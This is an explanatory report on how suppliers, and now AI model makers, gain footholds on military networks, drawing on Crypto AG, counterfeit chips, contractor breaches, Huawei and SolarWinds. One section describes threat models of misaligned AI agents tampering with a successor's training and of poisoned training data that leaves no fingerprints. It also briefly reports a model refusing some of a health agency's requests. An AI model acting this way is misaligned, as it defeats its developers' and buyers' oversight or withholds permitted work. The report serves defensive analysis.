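# Military procurement as a route by which AI systems reach critical networks

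## How a supplier gains a place on a military network

Armed forces buy much of their software from companies, and they have begun to buy artificial intelligence in the same way. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between the company and the government. Some such systems run on networks that carry secrets, orders and weapons data. Is buying an AI system enough to put it on a critical network?

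Software ordinarily enters a military network through purchase, without anyone having to break in. Besides a signed contract, a product needs the agreement of several officials before it goes on a network, and what they agree to determines how much access the supplier keeps afterwards. A supplier here is any company that sells goods, software or services to an armed force, directly or through another company. A foothold is lasting access to a network, whether through a product, an update, a support service or an account. Most of what outsiders know about such purchases concerns the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

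### Separate networks

The Pentagon keeps information of different sensitivity on different networks. *Network Services*, the service catalogue of its network agency, DISA, lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for secret data, and JWICS for top secret data and closely held intelligence. NIPRNet gives users access to the internet, according to an older DISA fact sheet, *Network Services (NS)*. SIPRNet supports the system through which commanders direct their forces. JWICS began as the core network for military intelligence, but an official told the Department of Defense's news service that people now use it as "the daily system" because staying on it is easier than switching back and forth to SIPRNet.

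Weapon systems make up a fourth group, though they hardly form a single network. According to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a study by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, software can power a system on and off, aim a missile or maintain a pilot's oxygen supply. Many weapons connect to networks that link to other systems, and many rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit any flaws in it. In tests between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers with fairly simple tools took control of weapon systems under development and went largely unnoticed. Those results are old and the military has since changed its rules, but they show that a weapon can be exposed without ever connecting to the public internet.

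Because SIPRNet is separated from the internet, a stranger online cannot simply open a connection to one of its computers, and a program on it cannot freely send files to a server abroad. But separation cannot stop what people carry across. In 2008 a thumb drive in the Middle East took an intrusion from unclassified networks to classified ones. "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, told the Council on Foreign Relations. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Some insiders were not convinced, as that title indicates, but who was responsible makes little difference to how much protection separation provides.

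Most crossings are deliberate and proper, since programmers mostly work on the unclassified side and their software has to be moved across. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told FedTech (2022) that the agency had moved much of its software development to the unclassified side, partly to use new cloud services, and wanted to "build and deploy from the unclassified network to JWICS". JWICS, a top secret network, therefore regularly receives software from a less protected one. The boundary between the networks also does not control what a program does with the data around it once it has arrived.

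### Four kinds of access

A supplier's most obvious foothold on a network is its product. Once an administrator installs a program, it runs with the permissions the administrator gives it for as long as it stays installed. It also includes work by people the supplier may never have met. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a surveillance drone whose camera images pass through OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and then through machine-learning frameworks that depend on hundreds of other packages written by contributors around the world. A manufacturer can also change owners. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) recounts that Pentagon officials visiting the F-35 fighter's prime contractor found robotic arms on the assembly line from a German manufacturer now owned by a Chinese company. The Pentagon concluded that the arms had not harmed the aircraft, but its investigation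 also found cybersecurity concerns, and the contractor disconnected the robots from the internet.

Updates are a separate route, because they keep arriving after the buyer has chosen the product. Accepting each update means trusting the supplier again, but refusing it leaves known flaws unfixed. Just Security cites the SolarWinds case of 2020, in which attackers gained access to many government and company systems at once by compromising a trusted update mechanism.

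The people who maintain a product or support it remotely may need an account on the buyer's system, sometimes with an administrator's powers, and that account can stay open for years. They may not work for the company named on the contract, or live in the same country. MeriTalk's *GAO Warns DoD on Supply Chain Blind Spots* noted growing scrutiny of defence contractors that use foreign entities to provide services.

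The fourth kind of access is outside the military network. Suppliers keep government data, such as designs and contract files, on their own systems, and sometimes hold login details for government systems. Cloud companies also host the government's work on their own machines. The Pentagon grades cloud services by impact level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold; level 6 covers secret data. An intruder in a supplier's office network may get what it wants without entering SIPRNet.

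In the one case that a court has examined closely, an AI supplier kept less access to its models and less control over them than the Pentagon first alleged. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role in putting its models on Pentagon systems ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. After that, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The model is static, so Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. These facts come from Anthropic's own sworn statements, but the government, which had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, offered nothing to rebut them.

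The finding covers one supplier and one way of delivering a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can intervene in real time, and the model refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The court noted that the remaining safeguard on the national security version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The same company can therefore have quite different access to two government customers, depending on which version each one bought and whose machines it runs on.

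### Contractors beneath contractors

The company that signs the contract with the government is the prime contractor. It buys from subcontractors, which buy from others, down to the makers of small parts and raw materials. The Pentagon estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers contribute to its weapons and other goods, and GAO found that the Pentagon knows little about the great majority of them.

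The Pentagon has limited information about the F-35's suppliers, although few programmes have had more attention. The main federal purchasing database lists 115 active F-35 contracts for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and gives the United States as the country of origin for 114 of them, but it has no information on their subcontracts. The Pentagon learned that some of the aircraft contained prohibited Chinese magnets because Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, found and reported them in 2023 and 2024. By April 2025, five years of work on a dedicated tracking system had produced country-of-origin data on the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the aircraft's 40,000 parts. Officials estimated that this covered less than 10 percent of the companies that provide components and materials for those parts.

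The Pentagon has limited knowledge of who supplies its suppliers, mainly because contracts do not require them to say and many would rather not. When the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's everyday goods, asked 63 suppliers for this information, 37 agreed and 22 declined or never answered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted five complete responses. Companies worry about revealing trade secrets and about the consequences of reporting a problem. For example, Chinese magnets stopped F-35 production for six months at a time, and the Pentagon also stopped paying the contractor. Some officials think a contract clause would obtain the information at little cost, while others expect it to be expensive. GAO recommended a trial and the Pentagon agreed, but GAO's tracking page lists the recommendation as open.

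GAO was looking mainly at physical goods, but an AI model can enter through the tiers of suppliers as a magnet can. Scientific American reported that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available, for data classified up to secret, on a platform from Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the military. The Pentagon knew that Claude was there, but it is much more doubtful that the Pentagon could have named the companies that supplied Claude's training data. Those companies are the lower tiers of an AI system's supply chain.

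### The hostile supplier and the compromised one

A buyer's checks should be judged against two kinds of supplier, hostile and compromised. A hostile supplier intends to use its product or its access against the buyer. A compromised supplier is honest, but somebody or something has subverted its product, its staff or its systems. Lockheed Martin reported the magnets because it had found them and was willing to disclose them. A hostile supplier would not be willing to disclose such a problem. A compromised supplier would not know about it, so it can answer every question on a security form truthfully and still deliver a harmful product.

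Subversion can come from people or from an AI system acting on its own. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name four threats to the soundness of AI models: states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. (An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run commands and take other actions; a misaligned one pursues goals that its developers did not intend.) They think states are the most likely culprits. They worry about AI agents because AI companies now use their models to write code and hope to automate much of their research. A misaligned model could therefore have many chances to tamper with the training of its successor, even if nobody at the company meant any harm.

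Insiders make the distinction between compromised and hostile suppliers slightly less clear. A supplier is compromised if an engineer secretly alters a model against the company's wishes, but hostile if its chief executive orders the same change, even though most of the staff may know nothing about it. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for scrutiny because they can often override security controls and influence the reviews that should catch them.

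AI makes both cases harder in two ways. Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, which a reviewer can in principle read, but a model learns its behaviour from vast amounts of data, and the buyer receives a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Someone who plants material in the training data can also change how the model behaves and, as Banerjee and Aarne put it, leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. Tampering can be hard to find in conventional software too. Automated tools missed the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program present in most versions of the Linux operating system, and an investigator found it in 2024 only because a computer was working suspiciously hard, as Just Security recalls. Some tampering with models can also be detected, since crude changes to the weights show up against the developer's saved copies. Still, a reviewer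 who suspects a piece of code knows what to read, while the buyer of a model mostly has to ask questions and judge the answers, which is why the government's lawyers could concede that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The other difference is that an AI agent may not need instructions from outside the network. Harmful software that depends on its operator's instructions loses much of its use where it cannot receive them, and this is a large part of the protection that separation gives. An agent can read what is in front of it, choose a next step and take it with no link to its maker. The court noted that Claude can act in this way when it has tools, and the risk of behaviour that its trainers did not want rises when few people are watching. The maker's lack of access is less reassuring here than with a hostile supplier, because an honest maker cannot see that its model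 has gone wrong or switch it off.

### A planning assistant, from contract to daily use

Suppose a regional headquarters wants an AI assistant to help its officers draft plans for moving troops and supplies. The example is plausible, since in February 2026 Anthropic listed operational planning among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. The plans are secret, so the assistant has to run on SIPRNet.

A program office, the team of officials that buys a particular system, decides what the assistant must do and which databases it needs. A contracting officer then chooses a prime contractor and signs the contract. The prime contractor builds the user interface and the connections to the databases but does not train AI models, so it picks a model maker as its subcontractor. By then the model maker has decided, without any government official taking part, what data to train on, whom to employ and how closely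 to monitor its own systems.

The supplier then needs security approvals. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether a company may take part in classified work, and it took 18 months to approve Anthropic. Other officials decide whether the cloud service that will run the model can hold secret data (level 6). The model maker hands over the weights, and the cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its behaviour with set baselines and with what people would answer. If they follow the practice that the court described, the model maker does not supervise these tests. An authorising official reads the results and signs an authorisation to operate, a written decision that the system may run on the network with its known risks, although the system also brings any risks that went undetected and so are not in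 the file.

A system administrator installs the assistant and sets its permissions, which is probably the most important decision after the signing of the contract. If the assistant can only read supply records and write drafts, a bad plan has to get past an officer before it does any damage. If it can also book transport or send requests to other units, some of its mistakes, or its maker's intentions, take effect before anyone has reviewed them. The commander decides how far the staff may rely on the assistant, and the officer on duty, who may be tired and working at night, decides whether to check its fuel figures.

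After some months the model maker finishes a better model. The program office decides whether to adopt it, the testers start again, and the authorising official has to judge whether the old approval still covers a system with the same user interface but a new model.

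## Hostile suppliers, counterfeit parts and breached contractors before 2020

Governments had trouble with the makers of sensitive equipment long before they bought AI, and many of the rules an authorising official applies today come from particular cases. The cases from before 2020 concern cipher machines, chips, contractors' office networks, antivirus software and telephone network equipment. The oldest is the clearest example of a hostile supplier.

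### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. From the 1950s, American intelligence agencies used the company for their own purposes with the agreement of its Swedish owner. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became its joint owners. This account comes from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee had access to an internal American history of the operation.

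The company sold secure machines to NATO countries and Switzerland and less secure ones to everybody else, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020). The division was not strict, since DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) lists Italy and Spain among the countries that the two agencies monitored. More than 120 countries bought from the company, including Iran and Saudi Arabia, but the Soviet Union and China never did. A law firm in Liechtenstein concealed who owned the company, and most of the staff did not know.

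The agencies intercepted messages that customers sent and could read them because the machines used a weakened cipher, so the machines did not need to send anything back to Crypto AG. This is how the Americans read traffic from the Libyan embassy in East Berlin after the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque in 1986, and how the British received Argentine messages during the Falklands War. If a customer had asked whether Crypto AG could log in to its network, the truthful answer would have been no. Similarly, the finding that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon holds it is reassuring about harm that would require such access, but it has no bearing on a flaw that is already in the product when it arrives.

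In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and ordered weaknesses in its export devices, but the secret did not come out for more than forty years. The police turned to the army's signals office, which wanted to examine a suspect machine from abroad. The office did not get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor finally refute the allegation, though its engineers had noticed that the machine's circuits did not match the description in the user manual. The office then concentrated on the machines in use in Switzerland and had no staff to spare for the police's question.

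Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman for the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG, as a spy in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about any manipulation of the machines. When the Swiss press took up his story, the federal police questioned him again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two people could describe any manipulation, and the police gave up without establishing who owned the company. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993, but kept this from the political leadership. It was collecting details of the weak ciphers so that it could read foreign messages too. The CIA dissolved the company in 2018. The defence minister learned of the operation in August 2019, and the public in February 2020, after journalists obtained a copy of the CIA's internal history of it.

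GPDel concluded that the Swiss federal government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because Swiss authorities can inspect or influence a design only if the maker works in Switzerland. The committee assumes that Crypto AG never sold a weak machine to the Swiss government. But buying from a domestic maker does not guarantee security. Some time between 2002 and 2008, the defence ministry found out that a second Swiss company had sold insecure equipment to federal agencies and two large corporations. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that the broadcaster SRF later identified the company as Omnisec. By the time the ministry found out, Swiss intelligence had spent about a decade collecting details of weakened ciphers, which it could also use to check devices that Swiss customers had bought. That may be why Swiss specialists could find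 such weaknesses in the 2000s, although the signals office, working from one machine and a rumour, could not in 1983.

### Counterfeit parts

The counterfeiters whose chips turned up in American aircraft were after money. Armed forces keep aircraft for decades, and a chip's maker may stop producing it long before the aircraft retires, so contractors buy spares from independent dealers. In March 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating what those dealers were selling. "Counterfeit" in this trade covers both outright fakes and used parts cleaned up, relabelled and sold as new.

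Some large contractors and their testing companies reported 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeiting, involving about a million parts, to the Senate Armed Services Committee. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) dates the cases to 2009 and 2010. Investigators traced about 100 cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70 percent led to China, according to *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), the record of a committee hearing in November 2011. The totals are minimums because the committee had asked only part of the industry, and only about counterfeits that had been noticed.

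One of the traced parts was a transistor in the night-vision and targeting system of a Navy helicopter, the SH-60B. A dealer in Shenzhen sold the transistors to a distributor in Britain, which sold them to a company in California. That company sold them to a broadcasting firm in Massachusetts, which discarded them as electronic scrap. The recycling company that took the scrap also dealt in components and, because the packaging looked original, sold the transistors as new to a subcontractor in Texas. The subcontractor built them into filters for Raytheon, which delivered the system to the Navy. Raytheon learned of the problem from the Senate's investigators. Every American company in the chain may well have acted in good faith.

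Contractors that found counterfeits were slow to report them. In December 2009 a part fell out of its socket in the ice detector of a P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft that Boeing was building. BAE Systems, which made the detector, told Boeing in January 2010 that the part was a reworked old one and recommended replacing others from the same lot. Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011, after the Senate committee had asked about it. L-3 Communications found a counterfeit memory chip in November 2010, after installing the part in more than 500 cockpit displays. The company's prime-contracting division told the Air Force ten months later, one day before the committee's staff were due to meet the officials in charge of the affected aircraft, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012).

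The companies had little reason to hurry. The Missile Defense Agency spent nearly $2.7 million of taxpayers' money replacing suspect memory devices in the computers of its THAAD missiles. Some in the industry also argued that a counterfeit that passes a contractor's tests should work as well as a new part. Xilinx, whose chips the P-8A counterfeits imitated, told the committee that such a device may work at first, but nobody can predict how long it will last or what damage its circuits have suffered.

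Fake parts were very easy to buy online. GAO received 16 parts from vendors when it bought undercover on internet trading platforms, and none was legitimate, according to its *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). Some had part numbers that the committee's staff had made up. Vendors willing to supply parts that never existed would presumably also supply any certificate a buyer requested.

The committee published its full report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*, in May 2012. By then it had counted about 84,000 suspect parts from a single Shenzhen dealer, Hong Dark. Six months earlier, it had known of 28,000 parts that Hong Dark had sold to L-3, half of them identified as suspect. The committee also found that the industry had routinely failed to report such cases.

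The defence act that President Obama signed on 31 December 2011 required contractors to report suspected counterfeits within 60 days and to buy from the original maker or its authorised dealers where possible. When the Department of Defense proposed detailed rules in 2013, it said the intent was to hold contractors responsible for detecting and avoiding counterfeits. Its final rule on detection took effect on 6 May 2014 (Department of Defense, 2014), more than four years after the part had come loose in Boeing's aircraft. A further rule on permitted sources followed in 2016.

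These rules suit the fraud that prompted them. A chip's original maker can settle whether it is genuine, so buying from that maker, or from sellers close to it in the supply chain, is fairly safe. The rules would not have helped Crypto AG's customers, who received genuine, correctly labeled machines straight from the factory.

### Intrusions at Transportation Command's contractors

US Transportation Command moves American troops and their equipment around the world, largely in commercial aircraft and ships. Private airlines provide more than 90 percent of its passenger capacity and over a third of its bulk cargo capacity. The airlines and shipping companies plan this work on ordinary business networks. The command estimated that over 90 percent of the information about deployments and deliveries travelled on unclassified systems, where an intruder could try to delay a deployment.

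In April 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee began to ask how much U.S. Transportation Command knew about break-ins at its contractors. The committee counted about 50 successful intrusions or other incidents between June 2012 and May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and patient group that usually works for a government, and all of these were traced to China. The committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* (2014) says in its summary that the command knew of two of these intrusions, but its introduction gives the figure as one.

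Between 2008 and 2010 the Chinese military stole emails, documents, passwords and computer code from one contractor. In 2010 it stole flight details and passwords for encrypted email from an airline in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of carriers that promise the Pentagon their aircraft in an emergency. In 2012 it got into several systems on board a commercial ship under contract to the command. The committee also worried that an intruder who could copy a flight schedule in peacetime might also be able to disrupt it in a war.

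Since 2010, the command's contracts had included a clause requiring companies to report intrusions. The clause covered more than 80 companies, which had sent in two reports by August 2013. The committee asked 11 of these companies about intrusions in the first half of that year. Eight said they knew of none, though the senators pointed out that this did not mean none had happened. The other three listed 32 intrusions, including 11 by advanced groups. The companies had reported one of those 11 to the command.

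The clause was partly to blame. It covered only networks that held Pentagon data at the time of a break-in, and some airlines in the reserve fleet do almost no military business until a crisis. Its wording was also ambiguous, and none of the contractors who discussed it with the committee read it as the command had intended. Several did not know which of their networks held Pentagon documents.

The other part of the problem was inside the government. The FBI and the Pentagon's own investigators knew of at least nine more successful intrusions, but Transportation Command had heard of only one of them. Officials blamed confidentiality rules, but the committee found none that would have stopped them from passing on the victims' names. Pentagon agencies needed the FBI's permission to share its information, and in these cases none asked for it. The FBI could hardly have known whom to warn, either,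 because Transportation Command did not send it a list of contractors until 30 January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over. The list had 80 names and did not mark which contractors were essential to the command.

In September 2014 the committee released its findings and proposed a remedy in its draft of the next defence act. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, the Pentagon would have to designate "operationally critical contractors", those contractors would have to report successful intrusions by known or suspected government actors, and one office would receive the reports and pass them on. Congress enacted a version of this remedy that December. The following July the command's leaders told the senators that its security had improved significantly, according to FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat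 in cyber progress report* (2015), though they were describing their own work. A duty to report applies only to intrusions that a company has noticed, and eight of the 11 companies in the survey had noticed none.

### Submarine plans on a contractor's network

In January and February 2018, hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security broke into the computers of a company that did research for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The Washington Post reported the breach that June, but officials did not name the company. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines were to carry, signals and sensor data, and material from the Navy's electronic warfare library.

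All this was on an unclassified network. Each document may have belonged there, but officials told the newspaper that the collection as a whole was highly sensitive and could have counted as classified. The Pentagon's rules classified each file separately and assigned it to a network on that basis, and nobody was responsible for assessing how sensitive the files were when stored together on one contractor's server.

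Contractors already had to protect sensitive information and report breaches, but they mostly vouched for their own compliance. The Navy Secretary ordered a review of cybersecurity in the Navy and its suppliers. In 2019 the Pentagon began to design the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many contractors' security.

### Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE

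The next bans, unlike the earlier ones, did not depend on catching the supplier doing anything wrong. Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, makes antivirus software, which has to read almost every file on a computer, run with high privileges, take frequent updates and send suspicious files to its maker for analysis. This gives the maker about as much access as any outside company can have. In May 2017 the heads of six American intelligence agencies told a Senate hearing that they would not want Kaspersky's software on their own computers.

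That September the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky software on their systems and 60 to plan its removal, which was to begin after 90 days. An official told Congress in November that about 15 percent of the agencies that had replied had found some trace of it. The work was difficult partly because other companies had built Kaspersky's technology into their own products. The department said it was worried that the Russian government could exploit the software's access, with or without Kaspersky's help. The remedy was the same in either case, so the department did not have to decide whether Kaspersky was a hostile supplier or a compromised one.

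Newspapers reported in October 2017 that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret American files on the home computer of a man who worked for the National Security Agency, and that Israeli intelligence had warned the Americans. Kaspersky said that its program had recognised hacking tools on the machine and copied them as it would any malware, and that the company had deleted them once it saw what they were. The government did not publish evidence that the company had cooperated with Russian intelligence, and did not need to for a ban. In the defence act of December 2017, Congress banned Kaspersky's software across the whole government, including the Pentagon. Kaspersky sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the law a year later on the ground that Congress was guarding against a risk, not punishing the company.

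The government took longer to restrict equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies that supply telephone networks. In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that neither company had properly answered questions about its ties to the Chinese state, and it advised government agencies and their contractors to keep the equipment out of sensitive systems. The committee published no proof of a planted flaw. Its argument, like the later one about Kaspersky, was about what a government could make a company do. Congress first acted on the advice in December 2017, when it barred the equipment from the Pentagon's networks for nuclear deterrence and homeland defence. In August 2018 it forbade all federal agencies to buy the equipment and, from August 2020, to sign contracts with companies that used it as a substantial part of their own systems. The rule on contracts applied to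 contractors' own networks, where the Senate had found many intruders, and thousands of companies had to find out what equipment they were using.

Such a ban is simple to state, and the buyer does not have to argue over evidence that is secret or does not exist. But it can exclude an honest company because of where it is based. It also works only if the buyer knows which country is behind the supplier. Crypto AG's customers, for example, believed they were buying from neutral Switzerland.

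### Britain examines the source code

Britain accepted a supplier it did not trust. BT, its largest telephone company, signed a major contract with Huawei in 2005, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later complained that officials had not told ministers until the following year. By 2018 BT used Huawei's equipment widely in the backbone of its network, according to The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018). Removing the equipment would have been slow and expensive, so the government arranged to inspect it.

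The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and owned it through a chain of subsidiaries, which the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) sets out. Staff with British security clearances examined Huawei's equipment and source code, guided by the government's own security experts. Few governments have had so good a view of a foreign supplier's product. From 2014, a board chaired by a British intelligence official supervised the centre and advised the government each year on how far to rely on it.

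In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre had provided assurance for 2015–16 that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the board could offer "only limited assurance", a phrase it used again in the following years. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* attributes the board's doubts to concerns that the scheme had revealed by working properly; the centre had not become worse at its work. Most of the defects were probably already there in 2016, and the earlier verdict reflected how much the examiners had covered by then.

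The most basic problem was that the centre's engineers could read millions of lines of Huawei's source code and find nothing sinister, yet be unable to show that British networks were running that code. Telephone networks run binary code, the machine instructions that a set of programs produces from source code in a process called a build. To confirm that the two match, evaluators have to repeat the build and get the same binary. Huawei's build process was so irregular that for years the centre could not do this reliably.

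The code was also poor. One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, some with publicly known flaws. Several products relied on an old operating system that its maker would soon stop supporting. A deliberate weakness could look much like the accidental ones around it. Li and Soo wrote in the South China Morning Post that the board's 2019 report did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. Bad engineering is the likelier explanation, but anyone who found the defects first could still exploit them.

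Huawei did not repair the faults after they were found, although it promised to spend $2 billion on a programme to transform its software engineering. In 2020 the board wrote that it had yet to see anything that gave it confidence in the company's ability to complete the programme, and it described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest.

In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that Huawei would have to rebuild its products around components in which the centre could not have enough confidence. This led the government in July to ban the purchase of new Huawei equipment for 5G networks from the end of the year and to order operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Much of the detailed knowledge gained from a decade of evaluating particular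 Huawei products lost its value because the parts inside them were about to change.

Evaluation can establish that a supplier is careless and give the buyer solid grounds for demanding repairs, but it is much weaker as proof that a supplier is harmless. The centre had the supplier's own source material, permanent specialist staff and ten years, which few buyers of AI have. To do the same for an AI model, an evaluator would have to show that its weights came from the data and training that the developer had described. Training is much harder to repeat than a software build, and the evaluator would have to start again with each new model.

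### Two powers to exclude a supplier

Congress created the first general power to exclude suppliers in December 2010, before most of these cases had become public. To protect companies from favouritism, ordinary procurement law requires an agency to judge bids by criteria announced in advance and to give reasons for its choice, and it lets a losing bidder challenge the decision before the GAO or a court. This worked badly when the reason for rejecting a bidder was a secret intelligence report. Officials could disclose the report and perhaps lose the source, or withhold it and risk having to award the contract. The new power let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its most sensitive systems without disclosing the reasons, and it protected such a decision from the usual challenges.

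It began as a temporary measure that applied only to the Pentagon. The Kaspersky case then showed how little the rest of the government could do about a supplier. Homeland Security's order did not bind the Pentagon, so Congress had to pass a law naming the company to cover every agency, as it also did to ban Huawei and ZTE. Legislating against one company at a time was slow. The general ban on buying Huawei's equipment came almost six years after the House committee's warning about the company. Agencies also had no settled way to share what they knew about a supplier, a problem much like the one between the FBI and Transportation Command, so one agency could keep buying what another had quietly decided to avoid.

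The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of December 2018 set up a council of agencies to share information about suppliers and recommend orders excluding products from government purchases or removing them from government systems. It also gave civilian agencies their own exclusion power, and Congress made the Pentagon's older one permanent the same year. Unlike the earlier bans, neither law named a company, so officials could act against a new threat without returning to Congress. Lawmakers had Russian and Chinese companies in mind, and Quartz (2026) describes both statutes as built to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. Officials had never applied the label "supply chain risk" to an American company before March 2026, when the Pentagon used it against Anthropic.

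## Compromised updates, devices and support staff, 2020 to 2025

Congress wrote the exclusion powers of 2018 for suppliers that officials already had some reason to distrust. Officials had no such reason to distrust SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Administrators across the federal government used its Orion program to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. In 2020, customers installed routine Orion updates that contained a backdoor, hidden code that could let Russian intelligence into their networks.

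### SolarWinds and the signed update

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had broken into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The altered updates began to go out in March 2020, and nearly 18,000 customers received one. Wales, the acting head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, called these customers "exposed" in Senate testimony, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* (2021), and used "compromised" only for the far smaller number whose networks the intruders then entered. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, put that number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under one percent of the customers who had received the code. The true share is lower still, because some victims did not use SolarWinds products, as the chairman said at the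 Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021).

The agencies were the departments of State, Justice, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. The Week's *NASA, FAA reportedly among 9 federal agencies targeted in alleged Russian cyberattack* cites the Washington Post for the last two names, and neither agency confirmed or denied the report. In many cases the intruders seem to have wanted sensitive but unclassified communications, and they used their access to read email in Microsoft's cloud.

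Software companies sign their updates cryptographically so that a customer's computer can confirm that the file came from whoever holds the company's signing key and that nobody has changed it since. In *Future Cybersecurity Architectures*, McKeown, Joyce and Chase (2021) told the Senate on behalf of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency that the intruders put their code into Orion while SolarWinds was still producing the update, and that SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine certificate. The signature was therefore valid, and customers who installed updates promptly, as security guides advise, got the backdoor sooner.

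Rebuilding the software from reviewed source code, as Britain's examiners tried to do with Huawei's, might have exposed the change, but ordinary customers have far less access than those examiners had. A signature on model weights can likewise confirm which company released them, but not what happened during training.

FireEye, a cybersecurity company that was itself a victim, noticed an intrusion into its systems in November 2020 and later informed SolarWinds, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. By then the intruders may have been inside SolarWinds for 22 months, and the altered updates had been circulating for about eight. FireEye's staff had seen someone move between machines and gain higher privileges. Their expertise in finding intruders helped a good deal, but they were investigating their own network, and no government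 rule had required them to examine Orion. Federal officials learned of the campaign only afterwards. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, complained that the government's multibillion-dollar defences had missed it, The Washington Times (2021) reported.

Once officials knew, they acted much faster than they had over Kaspersky. CISA told civilian agencies on 13 December to shut down the affected versions, and within 72 hours every agency that had reported using one had done so. But removing Orion did not remove an intruder who had already moved to other systems. GAO warned a year later that the Russians might still have undiscovered access to some networks (quoted in House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022). Investigators could not settle the matter, partly because agencies differed in how much data they had kept.

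The Pentagon's chief information security officer told senators that it had been running 1,500 copies of Orion and that 560 of them contained the backdoor, Federal News Network reported. The Pentagon's sensors showed no sign that anyone had used the backdoor, and specialist teams found none when they searched a few of the installations more thoroughly. The officials concluded that intruders had not compromised the military network. They may well be right, but they were relying on an absence of traces. The Pentagon's procurement checks had not kept the altered program out, and the network probably escaped partly because the intruders chose other targets.

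Another 37 defence companies told the Pentagon that they had been exposed, according to Nextgov's *37 Defense Industrial Base Companies Affected by SolarWinds Intrusion* (2021). Rear Admiral William Chase, one of the Pentagon's witnesses, said that CMMC, the Pentagon's new certification scheme for contractors, would not necessarily have prevented this. A contractor could therefore have met every requirement and still installed the backdoor. Chase thought that a company at the scheme's highest level, then level five, would probably have had the tools to notice intruders moving through its network, as FireEye did.

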